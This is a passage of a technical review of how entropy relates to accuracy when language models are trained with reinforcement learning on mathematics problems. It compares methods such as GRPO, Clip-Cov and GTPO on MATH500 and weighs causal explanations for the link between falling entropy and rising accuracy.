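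The results depended on the model and the problems. On past AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated with little improvement, while two stronger models improved steadily in the early epochs. In another run on difficult data, entropy fell and accuracy did not improve. Without clipping, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH500 within 100 steps, then deteriorated sharply around step 150, when its gradients exploded. Chen, Li and colleagues conclude that entropy and performance have no deterministic causal relationship.

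Their explanation of the gains is less convincing. They calculate how much advantage correct responses lose when rewards are random instead of accurate, and show that strong models lose less. With 16 responses, the expected loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. But these losses equal the total advantage that the correct responses would have received with accurate rewards, so the expected signal is zero for both strong and weak models. The calculation can help explain why strong models fluctuate less, but not why they improve.

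Park and colleagues saw entropy fall under random rewards in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. Earlier experiments by Rulin Shao and colleagues had found that such rewards produced clear performance gains for Qwen but little or no gain for the other two. Similar changes in entropy thus accompanied very different changes in performance. Memorized test problems may account for part of Qwen's advantage.

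### Six methods compared

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compares six training methods on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using the same data, optimizer and sampling. One of them, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training. The table gives final MATH500 results, except for Clip-Cov at 7B, where it gives the last result before the run failed. EP-GRPO uses entropy to weight the advantages.

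| Method | 3B, one attempt | 3B, 64 attempts | 7B, one attempt | 7B, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.6% | 92.8% | 36.0% | 94.8% |
| GRPO | 63.8% | 93.0% | 71.8% | 93.0% |
| DAPO | 64.4% | 91.2% | 77.2% | 92.6% |
| Clip-Cov | 65.4% | 93.2% | 72.8% | not given |
| KL-Cov | 62.6% | 93.6% | 68.6% | 94.0% |
| EP-GRPO | 61.4% | 93.2% | 73.2% | 94.8% |
| GTPO | 61.0% | 85.6% | 71.0% | 89.6% |

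Final accuracy did not follow entropy. GTPO scored 61% and 71% on MATH500, close to GRPO, although its entropy fell almost to zero early in training. At 3B, Clip-Cov's final entropy was among the lowest and its accuracy among the highest, while KL-Cov kept more entropy and scored lower.

GTPO's accuracy is consistent with Cui and colleagues' formula, in which a model reaches its ceiling as entropy runs out, and it is evidence against the common worry that early collapse ruins accuracy. However, GTPO had by far the lowest success rate in 64 attempts, below even the untrained models. Together with Park and colleagues' results, this suggests that losing entropy mainly narrows a model's range of solutions.

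The 7B run with Clip-Cov, a method designed to protect exploration, failed differently. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and stayed near zero. (The paper's results table gives 72.8% for step 3,600, without explaining the difference.) Responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a boxed final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once nearly every response fails, GRPO-style training has almost no signal left, so the model can't easily recover.

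*What Broke & Why* (2026) also reports good results with Clip-Cov, from an agent-training run that used almost the same settings as Cui and colleagues. Entropy declined slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64, and accuracy improved on single-hop questions, which need only one retrieval step.

Yu and colleagues used a single seed, 8,000 training problems and LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. With 500 test problems, sampling error alone is about 2 percentage points per score, so most of the gaps in single-attempt accuracy between trained models are too small to rank the methods. The comparison more reliably shows that models with very different entropies can reach similar accuracy.

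Yu and colleagues also found strong support for the covariance identity. It predicted the direction of the change in entropy in 42 of 44 intervals between checkpoints, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change. Earlier tests had found much weaker agreement, but they estimated the covariance from sampled tokens and advantages, whereas Yu and colleagues used the full vocabulary. The theory of how entropy changes can therefore be accurate even if entropy is a poor guide to performance.

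### A conditional law or a common cause

The entropy formula may be a law that holds only in runs without interventions. Alternatively, the same updates may lower entropy and raise accuracy, with neither change causing the other. Both views are consistent with the original fits, because a common cause would also produce a regular curve in runs without interventions.

Yu and colleagues' measurements suggest one way a common cause could work. Failed responses had higher average entropy than successful ones in all the models they examined, and the difference usually persisted when they compared responses to the same questions. Suppose failed responses average 0.4 nats and successful ones 0.2. If training raises the pass rate from 30% to 70%, average entropy falls from 0.34 to 0.26 nats, even if neither kind of response becomes more predictable. A plot of pass rate against entropy would then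 be a straight line. This effect can't explain a fall in entropy to nearly zero, but it would contribute to the curve in every run with real rewards.

The intervention results fit a common cause of changes in entropy and single-attempt accuracy better than a direct effect of entropy on accuracy. Jin and colleagues raised accuracy while holding entropy near its starting level, and Park and colleagues changed entropy substantially with little effect on accuracy. Entropy may still affect accuracy indirectly, because a model can learn only from responses it samples, and sampling a wider range of solutions could raise accuracy later in a long run. KL-Cov's gain at 32B might be such an effect, but none of these studies repeated that experiment with several seeds or separated the effect of entropy from those of KL-Cov's other changes.

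The evidence is also narrow, because almost all the experiments with real rewards used Qwen2.5 models and mathematics problems. The closest replication outside that family is Park and colleagues' work with Llama 3 on grade-school mathematics. There too, higher-entropy settings helped the model solve more problems over several attempts but left its average accuracy about the same.
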